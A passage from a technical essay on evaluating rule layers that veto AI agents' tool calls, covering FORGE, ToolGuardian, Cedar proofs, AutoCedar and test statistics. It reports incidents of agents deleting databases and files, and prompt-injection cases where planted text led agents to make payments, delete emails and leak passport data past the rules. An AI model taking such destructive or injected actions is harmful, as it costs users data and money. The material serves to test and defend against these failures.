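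PocketOS could have limited the agent's command line to a list of approved network addresses. This default-deny rule would have blocked the deletion without mentioning it, unless Railway's address had been on the list for another purpose, such as deploying code. In that case, PocketOS would have needed a narrower token. It would be unreasonable to expect a rule against this particular deletion, because the founder, Jer Crane, says the company created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Online commenters mostly blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa, but Railway was better placed to notice that the token allowed more than managing domains.

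The layer can also miss a harmful action taken through a tool it guards. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. A rule that allows deletion only inside the project folder can miss this if it compares the text of the path without first following each link to its real location.

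A change made through an unchecked route has no matching call in the layer's log. To find such changes, someone has to compare the log with records kept elsewhere, such as the hosting company's list of deletions. Keeping powerful credentials away from the agent also helps. FORGE can add a credential to a request after approving it, so the agent never holds a token it could use on another route.

### False or outdated facts

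In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. SecurityLab (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that backups restored only part of the data, and blames the damage partly on the agent's unrestricted rights.

A short rule that refuses any command to erase data from the live database would have stopped this. Anyone who connects an agent to a live database could be expected to write that rule or withhold the password. But the layer must identify independently which database the command will reach, for example by comparing the connection's address with a list that a person maintains. If it instead reads a label such as `environment = test` from a project file, and the label is wrong, the layer misidentifies the database just as the agent did, and its log records a permitted deletion of a test database.

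A rule can also fail when someone manipulates the business records it relies on. One of the banking rules that Yu and colleagues compiled for AgentDojo allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so anyone who can influence that history can get around the rule. Their tests don't measure this risk, because AgentDojo's planted text can change descriptions in existing records but can't create new ones. They recommend adding conditions, such as accepting only recent entries or asking the user to confirm.

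Facts can also go out of date between the check and the action, as with the hazards Zheng and colleagues left out of their guards' conditions. In all these cases, the verdict looks normal in the log. Storing the facts behind each verdict, with their source and time, lets someone check a sample of them against an independent record such as a bank statement.

### Rules weaker than their clauses

Yu and colleagues' banking policy forbids any change that the account holder didn't ask for. But the code for the corresponding rule counts a payment as requested if the recipient is in the transaction history. In a task where the user had only asked a question, planted text led Llama-3.3-70B to send $40,000 in four payments to known payees, and the layer allowed all four. The benchmark recorded no successful attack, because the money didn't reach the attacker.

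A similar rule for office tasks let the same model delete 37 of the user's emails by following instructions planted in text it read. These also counted as failed attacks because the layer had blocked the attacker's main goal. The attack success rate can therefore be zero even when attacks do real damage.

Chance also affects how strict a compiled rule is. Yu and colleagues compiled their travel policy twice with the same model. In one version, the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. The user had asked for an email, so the rule let an agent create a calendar event requested in planted text. In the other version, the rule compared the event's title with the user's request and refused the same call on replay.

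Comparing two compilations is therefore an easy way to find clauses that need a closer reading. A weak rule can be detected only from the calls it allows, so reviewing refusals won't help. A reviewer has to compare a sample of the allowed calls with the clause. For payments, Yu and colleagues suggest requiring a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested this.

### Harm assembled from acceptable calls

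*ToolGuardian*, by Ravindran and Deochake (2026), describes a system that inspects third-party tools before an agent may use them and then checks each call. In one of its examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and each call is acceptable by itself, but together the calls can move private records to an outside service.

Ravindran and Deochake tested a version of the system without rules about combinations. It still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight scenarios with several steps.

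Writing a separate rule for each dangerous combination of tools soon becomes impractical. The 16 tools in Ravindran and Deochake's study form 240 ordered pairs and 3,360 ordered triples. ToolGuardian instead records what each tool can do, such as read sensitive data or send data out. One rule can then cover every pair in which a tool that reads sensitive data passes its output to one that sends data out. Someone still has to think of the dangerous pattern before writing the rule. Ravindran and Deochake tested only short workflows, and they note that in longer ones the risk may build up through intermediate files, repeated transformations or delayed effects.

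The pattern is harder to detect when several agents share the work. If one agent reads the records and writes a summary, and another posts the summary, a layer that keeps a separate history for each agent never sees both steps in one history. FORGE can trace the dependency between agents, but only through channels it records. Palumbo and colleagues found an additional channel in OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, where agents with different owners could pass information through shared memory, and had to write rules for it. They also warn that FORGE's graph may be incomplete when one function starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't intercept the messages those tasks send.

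A single log of all the agents' actions makes these harms easier to see. A reviewer can search it for sensitive reads followed by outgoing messages, or for small payments that add up to a large one. The layer can also use the log to enforce limits on totals and on data flows.

### Harm in the meaning of text

In another of Yu and colleagues' travel tests, planted text led an agent to email the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had asked it to write to. The rule matched the policy, but the policy only prohibited sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named, so it didn't cover this harm.

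A stricter rule could search outgoing emails for card numbers, which have a recognisable format, but it would miss a confidential plan that the agent had paraphrased. FORGE's rule on tainted and secret data avoids this problem by tracking where the text came from. That rule would probably have blocked the email if the recipient counted as an outsider. However, it would also block a legitimate hotel booking that included the passport number if the agent had first read an untrusted web page.

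The layer checks tool calls, so it misses harmful text that appears only in the agent's answer to the user. In four travel runs with a different model, planted text got the agent to recommend a particular place in its answer. The few attacks whose effects still got past FORGE on AgentDojo also worked through the agent's final answer, which Palumbo and colleagues didn't have FORGE check.

Tool logs don't show misleading answers, so a team learns of them from complaints or by reading conversations. A second model can screen text before the agent sends it, as long as that model can only add refusals. Withholding data is more dependable, because an agent can't leak what it has never read. An agent that compares hotel reviews, for example, doesn't need access to passport numbers.

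### Permitted but mistaken actions

Most calls that a policy permits would still be wrong for a given task. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The layer refused, and the agent instead deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the planted text had asked it to delete. The layer allowed this because its rule required the user to have named the file, and the number 1 appeared in the request as a list number.

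In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports a more damaging mistake. The customer asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and the agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups, and left an empty disk in their place. This is one user's account, and the thread contains no explanation from Railway. Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, so either that safeguard failed or the user approved a change without realising what it would do.

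It's hard to write a rule against replacing a database by mistake, because replacing a broken one is sometimes the right repair. Making actions reversible works better. Delaying deletion by 48 hours protects the data whatever the agent intended, and gives people time to notice the mistake. It also helps to show the user the exact effect before the action, such as "this erases 400 MB of backups".

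A cruder option is to reserve some actions for people. Railway's documentation describes a file-deletion command that won't run when an AI agent invokes it. This rule works without any check on whether the deletion makes sense, as long as the system can detect that the caller is an agent. In the PocketOS case, Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from any other program.

If people often undo an agent's permitted actions soon afterwards, this is a warning sign that the agent is misunderstanding its tasks, even though it breaks no rules.

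### Failing to act

An agent can also do harm by doing nothing, such as never paying a refund that a customer is owed, and a layer that can only block actions can't force it to pay.

The layer may even cause the failure. With Yu and colleagues' airline rules in place, Llama-3.3-70B made 28 state-changing calls in 250 runs, down from 413, and the layer refused another 250 attempts. Only two of the 28 calls broke the policy, and the task success rate doubled, so the rules appear to have worked well.

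Kang and colleagues classify 26 of the 50 airline tasks as calling for a booking or a change. With five runs per task, the agent should have changed something in 130 runs. The 28 calls can have served at most 28 of those runs, so in at least 102 (78%) the customer should have received a change and got none. Most of the successes must have come from tasks where the right outcome was to change nothing.

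In one of Yu and colleagues' transcripts, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the layer blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then apologised and transferred the customer to a human instead of asking for another confirmation.

Violation rates don't account for required actions that the agent never proposes, so a team should also count how many required actions the agent completes. A separate program that doesn't depend on the agent's proposals can search the order database every night for returned items that haven't been refunded after ten days, then alert a person.

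### What FORGE and ToolGuardian ask their users to trust

Both systems come with a list of assumptions, which shows where their authors expect failures:

| | FORGE | ToolGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The intercepting code, the tracking of dependencies and the monitor work correctly | Rule evaluation and the runtime checks work correctly, and tools can't tamper with them |
| Facts | Events, dependencies and identities are recorded accurately | Descriptions, test runs and source code reveal the tool's behaviour |
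| Rules | They express what the user wants and don't let agents alter the monitor or the policy | A wrong rule or a missing exception can produce a wrong decision |
| Model | May attempt any action | Nobody has tampered with its weights or the software that runs it |
| Tools | May return hostile content | May contain hidden malicious code |
| Not covered | Channels that FORGE doesn't intercept | Attacks on the operating system or hardware, and behaviour that its tests can't observe |

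FORGE and ToolGuardian could complement each other. FORGE can block a tool call, but it can't detect everything the tool does after the call goes through. ToolGuardian examines that behaviour by running each tool in a controlled environment and, where possible, analysing its source code.

This reduces but doesn't remove the need to trust the tool. Ravindran and Deochake tested eight benign tools and eight malicious ones. The descriptions of the malicious tools gave no hint of their hidden behaviour. ToolGuardian's logical rules, applied to descriptions and test runs, rejected six of the malicious tools and admitted the other two with restrictions or a warning. They restricted all eight benign tools but rejected none. With source analysis added, they rejected seven malicious tools and two benign ones. The benign tools included one for controlling a terminal, which needs the same powers that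 make a malicious tool dangerous.

At runtime, ToolGuardian classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios and the rules together. They acknowledge that this shows only that the system implements its specification. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, and they note that "determinism is not the same as correctness." They also tested only tools built for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

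### Does a rule layer create false confidence?

Critics can argue that a rule layer makes people careless. People know that an agent may ignore a prompt, but they can more easily mistake a formal guarantee for a promise that nothing will go wrong. Developers often report zero violations, but they count only violations of the rules that the layer enforces. A manager who takes this to mean zero harm may give the agent broader access, and failures that the rules don't cover can then do more damage.

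Railway's tool server offers agents a fixed set of tools, which prevents other calls through that server. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, or find a token on disk and bypass the server, which is roughly what happened in the PocketOS deletion. In Railway's response to the deletion, Abdelwahab is overconfident in recommending that agents connect through the server "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

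Defenders can reply that the layer reduces what people have to trust and makes it explicit. People have to trust some intercepting code, a set of facts and a list of rules, each of which they can test, rather than trust the model to behave well in every situation, which nobody can check by reading its weights. When the calendar event got through, Yu and colleagues could identify the rule responsible and a stricter one that would have refused it, whereas there is usually no single line to repair when an agent ignores a prompt.

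The reply is a convincing argument for building the layer, but it doesn't answer the worry about how people behave, because a list of assumptions protects only those who read it and act on it. Neither *ToolGuardian* nor the FORGE paper tests whether people supervise an agent less closely once it has a layer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Until someone measures how often the layer misses something, a team should assume that it sometimes will, and should give the agent narrow tokens, delay deletions and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. At PocketOS, the agent's request passed every check, and the company got its data back because Railway could still recover the deleted volume.

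## Checking how much the rules cover

When a developer reports that a veto layer has "100% coverage", the number may refer to any of three things, each with its own denominator:

- **Route coverage:** of all the routes by which the agent can change something outside itself, the share on which the layer checks the change first.
- **Clause coverage:** of all the clauses in the written policy, the share that have a rule.
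- **Case coverage:** of all the harmful cases in a stated set, the share that the layer refuses.

Suppose the shop's agent can move money by four routes: a refund tool, a store-credit tool, a command line and a saved payment token. The policy has ten clauses. The test set has 20 harmful requests, all made to the refund tool. Five exceed the $1,000 cap, and the other 15 would pay back more than the customer paid. None breaks any other clause.

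| Layer | Routes it checks (of 4) | Clauses with a rule (of 10) | Harmful cases it refuses (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: enforces only the cap, but on every route | 4 (100%) | 1 (10%) | 5 (25%) |
| B: has a rule for every clause, but guards only the refund tool, and its rule on totals reads an argument the tool lacks | 1 (25%) | 10 (100%) | 5 (25%) |
| C: enforces the cap and the total, but only on the refund tool | 1 (25%) | 2 (20%) | 20 (100%) |

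The developers of layer C could truthfully report that it stopped every attack they tested, even though an agent with the payment token could still send any amount to anyone.

Route coverage has the least certain denominator, because nobody can be sure of having listed every route. PocketOS, for instance, didn't know that its token could delete a database volume. Requirements about procedure add more routes, because the agent can break them by sending a message or failing to ask a question, as well as by calling a tool. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that the agent follows a procedure only if it runs before every step at which the agent could first depart from that procedure. A layer that checks only state-changing calls therefore misses any earlier departure. This gap matters little for the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, where under 5% of the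 requirements concern the order of steps, but a lot for telecom, where 54% do.

Clause coverage is easier to count but often lower than the results suggest. Yu and colleagues extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. Their violation rates also cover only the clauses in their hand-written checks. A second model, given the full policy, flagged 14 of 100 sampled calls under clauses that those checks left out. It made many factual mistakes elsewhere in the audit, so 14 is a rough figure.

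To measure case coverage, the assessor has to decide whether a case is a single call or a whole run. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass the check at every step but still break the policy, because limits such as a referral threshold apply to everything the workflow has done. A test set of single calls can't include these violations. The right fix depends on where the restricted quantity changes. For example, if a later step can raise a refund after the layer has checked it, the check has to come after that step.

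### Asking for a harmful call that the rules permit

A test set contains only the harmful cases that someone thought of. A solver can search all the cases that a set of formulas describes, by looking for a state $s$ and a call $c$ that satisfy

$$D(s,c)\ \wedge\ \text{Harmful}(s,c)\ \wedge\ \text{Permitted}(s,c).$$

As in the queries for contradictory rules, $D$ describes what can really happen. Suppose the shop permits refunds that are under $1,000 and no larger than the customer's payment, and it wants never to pay back more than the customer paid. The three parts are then

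$$D:\ \text{amount}>0\ \wedge\ 0\le\text{refunded}\le\text{paid}$$

$$\text{Harmful}:\ \text{refunded}+\text{amount}>\text{paid}$$

$$\text{Permitted}:\ \text{amount}<1000\ \wedge\ \text{amount}\le\text{paid}.$$

The solver finds a case such as a payment of $899, an earlier refund of $300 and a new refund of $640. The new refund is under $1,000 and smaller than the payment, so the rules permit it, but the refunds would total $940, which is more than the payment. The gap exists because the rule compares each refund with the payment separately.

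The engineer changes the second condition to $\text{refunded}+\text{amount}\le\text{paid}$ and runs the query again. The same sum would now have to be both greater than the payment and no greater than it, so the solver finds no such case. This result holds for every payment, refund history and amount, which testing individual cases could not establish.

It also covers whole runs. An order starts with no refunds, and each refund the repaired rule permits keeps the total refunded at or below the payment, so no sequence of permitted refunds can add up to more than the customer paid.

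A layer that refuses everything would pass this query too. The engineer therefore also needs the opposite one, which looks for an acceptable call that the rules refuse:

$$D(s,c)\ \wedge\ \text{Acceptable}(s,c)\ \wedge\ \neg\text{Permitted}(s,c)$$

If any refund up to the payment is acceptable, the solver returns a case such as a full refund on a $1,200 laptop, which the cap blocks. Someone at the shop then has to decide whether the cap should block such refunds.

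### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on the same things as the layer itself: true and current facts, complete mediation, and a tool that pays exactly the amount in the call. The solver must also have finished, and the engine must evaluate the rules as the formulas state them. Two further assumptions concern the formulas:

- **The definition of harm is complete.** A refund to a stranger's card may be smaller than the payment, so the query above would never return it.
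- **$D$ excludes nothing real.** If someone adds the condition that new orders have no refunds, the first query finds no gap, although the shop still has one.

A variable missing from the formulas is particularly hard to notice. Suppose the layer has permitted a $640 refund on the $899 order, but the payment provider hasn't completed it, so the record still shows nothing refunded. The repaired rule then permits a second $640 refund. The proof was valid, but its formulas had no variable for pending refunds. Once the engineer adds one and includes pending refunds in the definition of harm, the solver returns this case. If the rule counts them too, the query again has no solution.

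### Cedar's analysis tools and verified engine

Cedar, the permission language used by AgentCore, comes with tools for such queries. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a toolkit, released in June 2025, that translates Cedar policies into formulas and passes them to a solver. The toolkit can find rules that never take effect and compare two versions of a policy. It classifies the new version as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other doesn't.

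The comparison is useful because people easily misjudge the effect of an edit. In an example from AWS, a shop gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. A developer then adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks stricter. The tool reports the new version as more permissive.

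To ask Cedar for harmful calls that the rules permit, an engineer can describe the harmful calls as a policy of their own:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund", resource)
when { context.refunded + context.input.amount > context.paid };
```

The shop never deploys this policy. An analysis checks whether any request satisfies both this policy and the real one, and returns such a request if it exists. As always with Cedar, another program has to attach the two amounts from the order record.

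The answer is unreliable if the analysis has bugs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS guards against this. Cedar's developers modeled the policy engine in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved that the model behaves as intended. Torlak did the same for five analyses, which check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy allows all that another does, whether two are equivalent, and whether two allow no request in common. If an analysis reports that no harmful request gets through, none does, and any harmful request it reports is a real example. Writing the proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors.

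These proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data is well formed, so they don't cover cases where a policy refers to a nonexistent customer record. They are also about the Lean versions of the analyses, whereas AWS runs separate Rust code in production. AWS tests the Rust analyses against the Lean versions every day on random inputs, which is good evidence that the two agree but not a proof.

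Cedar policies deserve a separate check for evaluation errors. A rule applies only if its condition evaluates to true, so an arithmetic overflow in a `forbid` condition silently removes the prohibition, as a missing record can.

The analyses are fast enough to run on every edit. On eight example applications, the solver typically answered each query in under 40 milliseconds, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of them. AgentCore runs similar checks when someone attaches a policy to a gateway and rejects the policy if it finds an error.

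### AutoCedar: fixing the target before writing the policy

General checks can't show whether a policy does what its author wanted. For that, someone has to state the intended result in a form a solver can use. In AutoCedar, by Vatsa and colleagues, this happens before a model writes any of the policy.

Their example is a musician who shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream released tracks, and the app denies everything else. A model turns each sentence into a small condition, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, AutoCedar calculates two limits for each action. The floor $F$ is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling $C$ is the largest set it may allow. The finished policy $P$ must satisfy

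$$F \subseteq P \subseteq C.$$

The right-hand part prevents the policy from permitting harmful requests, and the left-hand part prevents it from refusing acceptable ones. The policy may permit or refuse any request that the document leaves open, because such requests lie between the two limits.

A model then writes the policy and Cedar's solver tests it. If the test fails, the model gets a counterexample and is told to tighten or loosen the policy. For example, when Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. The model can't change the limits, so it can't pass by weakening the test.

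When given the target, this loop produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in one benchmark, using either GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. That result doesn't show whether a target is right. In a harder test, AutoCedar built the target from the text for 200 cases, each with a known correct policy. Its policy matched the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly.

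AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies passed their own targets, but 19 were wrong. In 17 of those, the target itself required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. So about 9% of the policies with a complete proof were too permissive, and the proof missed the error because it compared them with a faulty target.

In a third test, Vatsa and colleagues took 316 access requests from documents about healthcare, course registration and conference management. AutoCedar could express 270 of them in its vocabulary and decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Almost all of the difference comes from the healthcare document, where direct generation decided 51 of 189 requests correctly, compared with 58 of 64 for the other two documents.

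A language model reviewed the targets in these tests, so it is unknown how many of the faulty ones a person would have caught. Some errors look harmless. For example, if the vocabulary records only that a user's role is "band member", a member of any band can download the album, and every later check will accept this. A person reviewing a refund policy should look for the same type of mistake, such as a condition that "a manager" approved the refund when the policy requires approval from the manager responsible for that order.

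### Replaying recorded runs

Replay, which NOMOS uses to find rules that block legitimate work, can also measure how many harmful runs the rules would have stopped. It needs only recordings labelled as harmful or harmless, whereas a proof needs a formal definition of harm.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked thousands of recorded runs against five general rules in temporal logic. Each rule requires approval before one type of action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one.

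| Recordings | Runs in which a rule was broken |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmful STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

These rates would be unworkable for a veto layer. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real.

Much of the problem comes from the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and only six of the 483 STAC chains do. A rule against unapproved transfers therefore flags every transfer, as a simple list of risky tools would. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where ordinary work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The recordings also have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "within 24 hours of the approval".

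Better record-keeping alone wouldn't fix this, because an AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later. In τ-bench, where the user keeps talking to the agent, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend a collection of attacks set in conversations like τ-bench's.

Missing approvals explain the false alarms but not the missed attacks. A recorded approval can only keep one of these rules from flagging an action, so more approvals could not have raised the 70.1%. The rules missed 136 STAC chains, for example, because each ends in an action outside the five types, such as a change to a calendar or spam filter.

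Rules that used more of the available facts did better. One version flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. For banking payments, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, though there were only 25 such runs. It also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%.

A single planted line that looked like an account record reversed the new rule's verdict in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then had the rule accept a record only if it came from a lookup the agent had made, and the planted line no longer worked. Ordinary replay didn't reveal this weakness, because the weak and repaired versions gave identical results on the original recordings. An assessor therefore needs some attacks aimed at the rules as well as at the agent.

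### Deleting clauses on purpose

If every test passes, either the rules are good or the tests are weak. An assessor can tell which by deliberately damaging the rules and running the tests again. Suppose the shop's test is a request for a $640 refund on a $64 camera. If the assessor weakens the rule so that it ignores earlier refunds, the layer still blocks this request and the test still passes. The test set therefore needs a request on an order that already has a refund.

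*Agenra* (2026), which introduces an authorization language for agents, reports the effects of 67 systematic changes to a policy:

| Effect of the change | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Allowed something it shouldn't | 5 |
| Blocked useful work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| No change in the verdicts | 31 |
| Not a valid policy | 7 |

A test set made up only of attacks could have caught at most seven of the 29 changes that did damage. The 31 changes with no effect complicate this method, because a test that still passes after such a change hasn't missed anything. For policies in a language like Cedar, the comparison tool can check whether the changed policy is equivalent to the original, in which case no test could tell them apart. If they aren't equivalent, the solver can return a request on which they differ, and that request is the missing test.

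Deleting one clause at a time isn't enough, because another clause may block the same actions, as happened with the data check in ShiftGuard. When a policy has few conditions, an assessor can test every combination of failures. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) does this for a policy with seven conditions, which can fail in 127 combinations. The test gave each condition several good and bad values, including missing fields, wrong types, look-alike text, a reading exactly at the 30-second age limit and a future timestamp, for a total of 378,000 states. The evaluator permitted exactly the 54 states in which every condition held. The full set of checks took a few seconds.

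### MANTRA: generating cases from the manual

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates test cases from the whole manual, whereas people tend to write them for the clauses they remember. It splits the manual into linked passages and samples them, favouring those it has used least. For each sample, a language model invents a situation and writes checks on the agent's calls. In one example, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The agent must check the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and it must not create a purchase order.

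The model that writes the checks may misread the manual, so MANTRA has it separately describe what each tool requires and changes. MANTRA then uses the solver Z3 to search for disagreements between the checks and these descriptions. One search looks for a series of up to 16 tool calls that passes the checks but breaks a tool's requirements, which suggests that the checks are too weak or the requirements too strict. Another looks for a series that only one check rejects, because that check may be too strict. The model repairs whichever check or description seems wrong, and a person can resolve any remaining disagreements.

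The final benchmark contains 285 of the 703 generated cases and spans six domains. Anand and colleagues read every case that passed the automatic checks and found none in which the model had made the same mistake on both sides. However, the 418 excluded cases may well come from the less clear parts of the manuals, where rules are also most likely to be wrong. Someone using MANTRA to assess a layer should check which passages have no case.

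Six models then attempted the tasks, and none complied very reliably. In 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent had left out a call that the check required or that another call depended on. A veto layer can prevent some of these failures by refusing a later call until the agent has made the missing one, but it can't help if the missing call was the last step. An assessor can replay the calls from each failed run and count how often the layer would have refused one before the failure.

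### Passed tasks with skipped checks

An agent can pass a τ²-bench task despite skipping a required check. Kang and colleagues measured how often this happens on 40 telecom tasks, with four runs of each. Two of them independently listed the steps that the policy requires and their order, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, and confirming that the fix worked. GPT-5.4 without a guard followed the full procedure in only 35.4% of the runs that the benchmark passed. It got 86.4% of the individual steps right, but if a task had seven steps and each were independently right at that rate, only about 36% of runs would get all seven right.

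PolicyGuard, which guards state-changing calls, didn't improve this. Only 23.9% of its passed runs followed the full procedure, compared with 63.4% for PolicyGuide, which tracks the whole conversation. Because each system passed a different set of runs, a fairer measure is the share of all 160 runs that both passed and followed the procedure. That share was 17.5% without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. The same people built PolicyGuide and wrote the list of steps, so its results call for some caution.

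The problem is smaller but still common where the policy has fewer ordered steps. In Yu and colleagues' runs without compiled rules, 17 of the 98 airline runs that passed and 52 of the 239 retail runs that passed contained a violation. Most of those 52 retail runs count as containing a violation only if each change needs its own "yes".

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a layer has no failures in $n$ trials. If each trial has the same probability $p$ of failing and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

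$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Yu and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 288 trials on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which gives an upper limit of 1.04% on the attack success rate. But they paired each of 16 user tasks with each of nine attack goals and ran all 144 combinations twice, so the trials were not independent.

Running a combination a second time adds little. The rules always give the same verdict on the same call and facts, so a repeat tests them only if the agent does something different. The nine goals also overlap, since seven depend on whether the layer recognises the recipient of a payment as unknown. A flaw in that rule could have made many trials fail together.

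The upper limit therefore depends on what counts as one independent trial:

| Unit | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 288 | 1.0% |
| Combination of task and attack | 144 | 2.1% |
| User task | 16 | 17.1% |
| Attack goal | 9 | 28.3% |

The first row is reasonable for someone who will face only these tasks and attacks. For new tasks or attacks, the right number is further down the table. An assessor can't tell how far down from these results, because estimating how strongly trials are related means checking whether failures cluster, and there were no failures. Even 28.3% isn't a safe limit for new attacks, since the nine goals were not a random sample and a real attacker would look for one that works.

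Many of the trials also didn't test the layer, because the agent proposed the attacker's call in only 122 of the 288. With 122 as the denominator, the limit is 2.4%, even if all the trials were independent.

The zero also leaves out eight trials in which the agent made a planted payment to someone already in the account's history, because AgentDojo doesn't count those payments as successful attacks.

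To support a limit of 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Thousands of repeats of the same 144 combinations wouldn't count as independent trials. Additional tasks, and attacks that test different rules, would be much more useful.

### A checklist for an assessor

The early steps are cheap, and a serious failure in one of them can make the later ones pointless.

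1. List every route from the agent to an effect, including command lines, saved tokens and other agents. Make a harmless change through each route and confirm that it appears in the layer's log.
2. Number the clauses of the policy. Beside each, write the rule, model or person that enforces it, or "nothing".
3. For every fact that a rule reads, find out who can write it, how old it can be, and what the rule does when it is missing or causes an error.
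4. Have someone who didn't write the rules define the harms and the acceptable actions. Ask a solver for harmful calls that the rules permit and acceptable calls that they refuse.
5. Keep the assumptions with each proof, and treat "unknown" as a failure.
6. Delete or weaken each clause, then pairs of clauses, and check that at least one test fails each time the verdicts change.
7. Replay recorded runs. Read a sample of the permitted calls as well as the refused ones, and check whether the recordings contain the approvals and times that the rules need.
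8. Run the agent with the layer on ordinary tasks, on attacks against the agent, and on attacks against the rules' own facts. Count unwanted effects, skipped steps and required actions that never happened.
9. Report every percentage with its numerator and denominator. For a zero, also report how many trials actually tested a rule, and how many different tasks and attacks they came from.
10. After any change to the rules, compare the old and new versions. After a change to the tools or their permissions, start again at step 1.
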